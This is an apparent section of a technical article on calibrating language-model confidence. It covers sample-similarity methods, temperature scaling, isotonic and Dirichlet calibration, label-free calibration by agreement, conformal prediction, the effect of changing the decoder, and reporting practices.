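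Summaries and database queries have no short final answer to compare. *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how many words each output shares with the others and converts these similarities into a confidence. The simplest version averages them. Two others learn the conversion from a small set of labelled outputs, one with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and one with Bayes' rule. On nine datasets of questions, summaries and database queries, methods of this kind gave better-calibrated confidence than the baselines.

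The Bayesian version treats each similarity as independent evidence. Suppose a close match with another sample is twice as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, and the answer starts with a 50% chance of being right. Five close matches multiply the odds by 32 and raise the confidence to 97%. If all five samples share one misconception, they count as only one piece of evidence, which would justify 67% confidence.

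The samples in these tests came from six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5, so the similarities don't estimate probabilities under the model's own distribution. The learned conversion can correct for this, but Bhattacharjya and colleagues note that it works best if the user samples the same way in training and in use. Changing the decoder after training would make the conversion unreliable.

### Matching the estimate to the decoder

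The table gives a starting point for common cases. "Fresh samples" are drawn at temperature 1 without truncation. Every estimate still needs to be checked against labelled answers before it is used as a probability.

| Decoder | Access | Answer length | Suitable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, low temperature or truncated sampling | Text and a choice of settings | Short | Share of fresh samples that give the returned answer |
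| Greedy or beam search | Log-probabilities and beam search | Up to about six tokens | Agreement with weighted beams, after checking how much probability they cover |
| Beam search | Log-probabilities | Longer than that | Agreement with fresh samples, not the beam's own score |
| Sampling at another temperature, no truncation | Raw and processed log-probabilities | Short | Importance-weighted share of the existing samples |
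| Contrastive decoding, DoLa or SLED | Model weights | Short | Agreement with fresh samples, or raw sequence probability for ranking |
| Voting over reasoning runs | Text | Long, with one final answer | The winner's share among fresh samples |
| Settings fixed by the provider | Text | Any, with one final answer | Share of repeated requests that give the returned answer |
| Any, with many similar decisions to make | Model weights and thousands of labelled answers | Long, with one final verdict | A probe trained on outputs from the same decoder |
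| Any | Text and a small labelled set | Long, with no single final answer | Similarity to other samples, with a learned conversion |
| Any, with only one request affordable | Text | Any | Stated confidence, if it has passed a test on similar questions |

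## Recalibrating and testing the estimate

Any of these estimates can be too high or too low, by an amount that depends on the model, the questions and the decoder. Users can correct the error by comparing the estimate with labelled answers, which someone has marked right or wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the decoder, including the settings for any separate samples that measure confidence.
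2. Collect questions from the intended use, and label the answers that this decoder returns.
3. Compute the raw confidence of each answer exactly as the finished system will.
4. Split the questions at random into two parts, and fit a correction on the first.
5. Measure calibration and ranking ability on the second part, before and after the correction.

Testing on the questions used for fitting would make the correction look better than it is. For the same reason, all paraphrases of a question should go in either the fitting set or the test set.

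A small test set can also make a good correction look bad. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated, and 400 test answers fall into ten equal bins with an accuracy of about 80% in each. Chance alone then produces a gap of about 5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in a typical bin, so the ECE is about 0.05. To estimate the ECE that chance would produce on a particular test, one can repeatedly simulate outcomes from the stated confidences and compute the ECE each time. Only an observed ECE well above the simulated ones is evidence of miscalibration.

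Step 5 measures calibration and ranking separately because neither predicts the other. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2025) tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found their top probabilities consistently miscalibrated. In the models that did well, wrong answers still tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. More accurate models ranked their answers better but were no better calibrated.

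### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling, the repair described earlier for a model trained with RLHF, corrects a recorded confidence $c$ with a single number $\tau$:

$$c' = \frac{c^{1/\tau}}{c^{1/\tau} + (1-c)^{1/\tau}}.$$

One chooses the $\tau$ that gives the recorded outcomes the highest probability. With $\tau = 2$, 90% confidence becomes 75%, and 60% becomes 55%. If a question has several possible answers, the same operation applies to all their probabilities at once.

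Dividing the log-odds by a temperature never moves a confidence across 50%, so if answers given 70% confidence are right only 30% of the time, no temperature will correct the estimate. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can move a confidence past 50%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should not get a lower corrected one. Suppose 80 labelled answers have four raw scores, with 20 answers at each:

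| Raw score | Right answers | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 14 | 70% | 65% |
| 70% | 12 | 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 17 | 85% | 85% |

The accuracies at 60% and 70% are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges the two groups and assigns both the combined accuracy, 26 out of 40. It repeats this until no pair is out of order. The version in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) gives a new score the corrected value of the nearest score in the fitting data.

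When applied to a single confidence score, neither method can rank an answer above one that had a higher raw score. Temperature scaling therefore leaves AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. When Zollo and colleagues applied isotonic regression to token probabilities, average AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.647. Temperature scaling of a whole distribution over answers can reorder questions, but the effect was negligible in the judge experiments described earlier. Better ranking requires new information, such as further samples or the model's activations.

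### A correction used at the wrong temperature

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with two possible one-token answers. Its confidence is the more common answer's share of a very large number of samples. A developer fits an isotonic correction at temperature 1 and later lowers the temperature to 0.5 without refitting. The new questions have the same proportions as the old ones.

| Questions | Right answers | Share at temperature 1 | After correction | Share at temperature 0.5 | After the same correction |
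|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 (50%) | 60% | 50% | 69% | 60% |
| 300 | 180 (60%) | 69% | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| 300 | 225 (75%) | 84% | 75% | 96% | 90% |
| 200 | 180 (90%) | 96% | 90% | 99.8% | 90% |

The winning answers are the same at both temperatures, so accuracy doesn't change. At temperature 1, the correction reduces the ECE from 0.086 to zero. At temperature 0.5, each group's share rises to the value that the next group had at temperature 1, so the correction treats it as that next group. The ECE is then 0.11, which is worse than the uncorrected 0.086 at temperature 1. AUROC falls from 0.68 to 0.66 because the last two groups now have the same score.

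Suppose the system answers only when its corrected confidence is at least 75%. At temperature 1, it answers 500 questions with an average confidence of 81% and gets 81% right. At temperature 0.5, it answers 800 questions with an average confidence of 84% but gets 73% right.

Refitting at temperature 0.5 would restore the calibration, but with only ten samples per question, the top two groups would be harder to tell apart. All ten samples would agree on 68% of questions in the third group and 98% in the fourth, up from 16% and 68% at temperature 1.

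Other changes to the decoder make a correction inaccurate in other ways. For example, a correction fitted to sequence probabilities from a narrow beam would probably leave the probabilities from a wider beam too high.

By contrast, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared decoding temperatures on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU and found that expected accuracy on each question stayed stable. The confidence estimates' Brier scores and ranking were also stable. This is reassuring for estimates that temperature doesn't rescale, such as stated confidence, but less so for vote shares.

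### Calibrating the outcomes of a task

The three-stage method in *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) corrects the whole distribution over possible outcomes, then uses the corrected distribution to choose a new answer, whereas correcting a single confidence score leaves the answer unchanged.

The first stage maps each generated text to an outcome. For example, when a model rates how harmful a text is, both "Very harmful text, so a rating of five" and "Definitely a five" become the outcome 5. The researchers drew 20 samples per prompt and calculated the share of samples with each outcome, giving a vector $q$. They left temperature, top-k and top-p at the models' defaults, so these shares, and any correction fitted to them, are specific to those settings.

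The second stage calibrates $q$. The ideal correction $f^*(q)$ gives the true frequency of each outcome among all the questions for which the model's shares were $q$. No one has enough data to compute this for every $q$, so the researchers approximate it with Dirichlet calibration:

$$f(q) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \log q + b).$$

The vector $b$ can raise or lower an outcome's probability on every question, and the matrix $W$ lets the corrected probability of one outcome depend on the shares of all the others. Unlike temperature scaling, the correction can therefore change which outcome is most probable.

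The last stage is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the outcome with the lowest expected loss under the corrected distribution:

$$\hat\ell = \arg\min_{\ell} \sum_{k} f(q)_k \, d(k, \ell),$$

where $d(k,\ell)$ is the loss from answering $\ell$ when the truth is $k$. Suppose the corrected probabilities of ratings 1, 2 and 3 are 30%, 30% and 40%, and the loss is the distance from the true rating. Answering 3, the most probable rating, has an expected loss of 0.9, while answering 2 has one of 0.7.

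Tomov and colleagues apply a known result from decision theory to show that this choice has the lowest possible average loss among decision rules that use only $q$. The ideal correction gives the true frequencies of the outcomes among all questions with the same $q$, so the choice that minimises expected loss under those frequencies is the best single choice for that group. The theorem assumes the ideal correction rather than the fitted one. It doesn't cover greedy decoding or beam search, which use token probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee the best choice for any individual question.

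The researchers tested the method on two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models, using five-fold cross-validation. The table shows their results averaged over the four models.

| Task | Measure | Minimum Bayes risk, uncorrected | Minimum Bayes risk, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: rate a reply from 0 to 4 | Average error | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| HelpSteer: give two such ratings | Total error | 2.02 | 1.25 |
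| STSB: rate how similar two sentences are | Average error | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| MMLU: multiple choice | Accuracy | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| When2Call: use a tool, ask for details or decline | Accuracy | 66.9% | 71.9% |
| MAQA: list all valid answers | Hamming loss (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA: answer or abstain | Score (higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| SimpleQA: answer or abstain | Score (higher is better) | −0.16 | 0.01 |

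The method also beat greedy decoding, beam search and single samples in almost every case. The largest gains were in ratings, where models make consistent errors that a correction can learn. On HelpSteer, for example, models gave nearly the same rating for helpfulness and correctness, although the true ratings were less closely related. After correction, one model never gave a reply the top rating of 4, because whenever it favoured a 4, a 3 was closer to the true rating on average.

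The SimpleQA result is less impressive than it looks, because for three of the four models the corrected system abstained on every question. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a third of a point, and abstaining scored zero, so these systems avoided losing points by never answering. Only the largest Qwen3 model scored above zero, at 0.03.

ECE was mostly uncorrelated with these gains, because it includes errors in confidence that don't affect the decision to answer. With the SimpleQA scoring, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 25%. If a system is 99% confident and right 70% of the time, its ECE is 0.29, but it correctly chooses to answer because both figures are above 25%. If it is 30% confident and right 20% of the time, its ECE is 0.10, but it answers when it should abstain and loses an average of 0.07 points per question.

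Tomov and colleagues therefore propose task calibration error, the extra loss from acting on the uncorrected distribution instead of the corrected one. This measure correlated strongly with the actual gains. For the largest Qwen3 model on MMLU, it was 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points of avoidable error, and the actual gain was 9.9 points.

Temperature scaling accounted for little of this improvement. It can't change the most probable outcome, so it had no effect on MMLU or When2Call. On SimpleQA it made all four models slightly worse. One likely reason is that a temperature above one raises low confidences toward 50%. At a temperature of 2.5, a confidence of 10% becomes 29%, which is enough to make the system answer.

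### Whether calibration helps a system decide when to answer

Tomov and colleagues also state that calibration doesn't help with selective prediction, in which a system decides for each question whether to answer. They cite Guoxuan Xia's 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay, *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, which makes a narrower claim.

Xia imagines an image classifier that is right half the time. Its confidence model assigns 90% confidence to half the images, and the classifier is right on 80% of those. It assigns 70% to the rest, and the classifier is right on 20% of those. The confidence model is badly calibrated but separates the two halves perfectly. A user who wants 80% accuracy and has labelled images can get it by accepting only the first half. Without labels, the user would see an average confidence of 80%, accept every image and get 50% accuracy.

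Calibration therefore lets a user set a threshold without labels, and adjust it when the harm from a wrong answer changes, even though it doesn't improve the ranking. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer when its estimated probability of being correct is above 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. With an uncalibrated score, the user has to go back to the labelled answers after each such change.

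The broader claim also fits poorly with the paper's own results. Deciding whether to answer TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions is selective prediction, and calibration raised most of those scores by changing when the system answered. In a separate test, ranking improved on MMLU, When2Call and HelpSteer but declined on some other tasks.

### Calibration without labels

Labelled answers are often scarce, so Zollo and colleagues replace each label with a second sample from the model. They record a one if the two samples give the same answer and a zero otherwise. A single comparison is a noisy estimate, but its expected value is the probability that a new sample agrees with the first answer. Averaging the comparisons over many questions with similar raw confidence gives an estimate of how often such answers are repeated. Isotonic regression then converts raw confidence into this rate, so the finished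 system needs only one response per question.

They tested nine reasoning models on up to five sets of mathematical and factual questions, using 400 questions for calibration and 600 for testing. The table averages the results across the 36 combinations of model and dataset.

| Confidence estimate | Labels | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | None | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| The same, corrected by agreement | None | 0.069 | 0.647 |
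| Predictor trained on agreement, then corrected | None | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement with 100 new samples | None | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Predictor trained on correctness, then corrected | 400 | 0.051 | 0.732 |

The predictor in the third row uses the model's internal activations and five responses per training question, and it ranks answers better than token probability does. Ranking them using 100 samples works much better still, but takes a hundred times as much compute. Each bin has only about 50 test answers, so much of the ECE in the last row could be due to chance.

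The answers and the second samples can come from different decoders. The researchers drew answers at temperature 0.6 and second samples at 0.7, and a system could also return greedy answers and compare them with samples at temperature 1.

The method comes with a proof that its error shrinks as the number of calibration questions grows, whatever the quality of the raw score. But the proof concerns agreement, not correctness. If $C$ is the reported confidence, $S$ the true rate of agreement and $Z$ correctness (1 or 0), then

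$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

More unlabelled questions reduce the first term on the right but not the second, which is the gap between agreement and correctness. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA was about 40 points above its accuracy, and correcting the estimate to match agreement perfectly would not have closed that gap. A few dozen labelled answers are enough to detect an error that large, so even a label-free method should be tested on a small labelled set.

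These corrections, like those fitted to labels, can fail on new kinds of questions. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of mathematical problems and used it on another, it raised the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.101 to 0.140. The trained predictor did better, with an average ECE of 0.095.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. For a multiple-choice question, the method works as follows:

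1. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, such as 10%.
2. For each of $n$ labelled questions, compute one minus the model's probability for the right answer.
3. Sort these scores from low to high, and take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled questions and $\alpha$ at 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.80, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 20%. The right answer will be in the set at least 90% of the time even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets larger.

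The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the new question's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the labelled questions' scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns that removing the questions a model got wrong from the labelled set would break this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions. If 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, a method can meet a 90% target with sets that contain the right answer for 95% of the easy questions but only 70% of the hard ones.

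Free text is harder because no one can list all the possible answers. The usual approach is to sample some candidates and build the set from those. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that the samples may not include a right answer. If they include one for only 85% of questions, no threshold can reach 90% coverage.

Beam search has the same problem. According to *CoVeR* (2025), a guarantee for sets built from a beam holds only if the beam contains the right answer often enough. Applying the method separately at each token doesn't solve this, because the guarantees multiply, so 99% per token becomes only 37% for a text of 100 tokens.

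Changing the decoder breaks the guarantee even for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the threshold above was calculated at temperature 1, where the right answer to a two-option question has a probability of 25% and is included in the set. At temperature 0.5, its probability drops to 10%, so the set leaves it out.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect in eight small models. They combined four temperatures with three levels of numerical precision for the weights, giving twelve configurations. The table shows how often the prediction sets contained the right answer at temperature 0.5 with 4-bit weights, when the target was 90%.

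| Benchmark | Threshold from the same configuration | Average over the eleven others | Worst of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth benchmark, the average loss was only a few points. A mismatch mattered most when the model was used at a low temperature, but the effect varied so much between models and datasets that the researchers found no rule for predicting its size. Some mismatches produced sets that were right more often than the target. These averages mix changes in temperature with changes in precision, so they don't show how much each contributed.

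Pooling labelled data from all twelve configurations didn't solve the problem and reached only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro. A safer method is to compute a threshold for each configuration and use the largest. This restores the guarantee for those configurations but not for others, and it produces larger sets.

### Signs that a correction has failed

Several warning signs are visible without labels, so a running system can check for them continuously.

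| Sign | What it suggests | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores have shifted since fitting, such as many more answers at 100% | The decoder, the model or the mix of questions has changed | No |
| Many raw scores lie outside the range in the fitting data | The correction has no evidence for these answers | No |
| Corrected scores take only two or three values | Too few labelled answers, or a raw score that hardly varies | No |
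| Conformal sets have become much smaller or larger | The threshold no longer fits the decoder | No |
| ECE is low but AUROC is close to 0.5 | The score says little beyond the overall accuracy | Yes |
| ECE is low overall but high for one subject, language or answer length | Errors in opposite directions cancel out | Yes |
| Answers with nearly unanimous samples are often wrong | The samples share mistakes | Yes |

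If the raw scores shift, someone should label a new batch of answers to check whether the correction still works. The shift doesn't prove that it has failed, since the new questions may be easier.

### What to report with a confidence

Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend that researchers state whether the settings in use are fixed, vary in a stable mixture or are unknown, and test how far the results depend on them. The same advice applies to any confidence score. Someone who receives one needs to know:

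- the model version, numerical precision and prompt
- the decoder that produced the answer, with all its settings
- how the confidence was computed, including whether log-probabilities were raw, how many samples there were, and what rule grouped them
- the type of correction, and the number, source and date of the labelled questions behind it
- who or what judged the answers correct
- accuracy, ECE with its bins, Brier score and AUROC on separate questions, with the size of that test set
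- for conformal sets, the target, the measured coverage and the average size
- which changes of decoder or subject the developers have tested

A short statement can cover most of this, as in this invented example: "Confidence is the share of 30 samples, drawn at temperature 1 without truncation, that agree with the greedy answer. We corrected it by isotonic regression on 400 customer questions from October 2026, labelled by two staff members. On 600 further questions, accuracy was 72%, ECE 0.04 in ten equal bins, Brier score 0.16 and AUROC 0.78. We have not tested other sampling settings or languages other than English."
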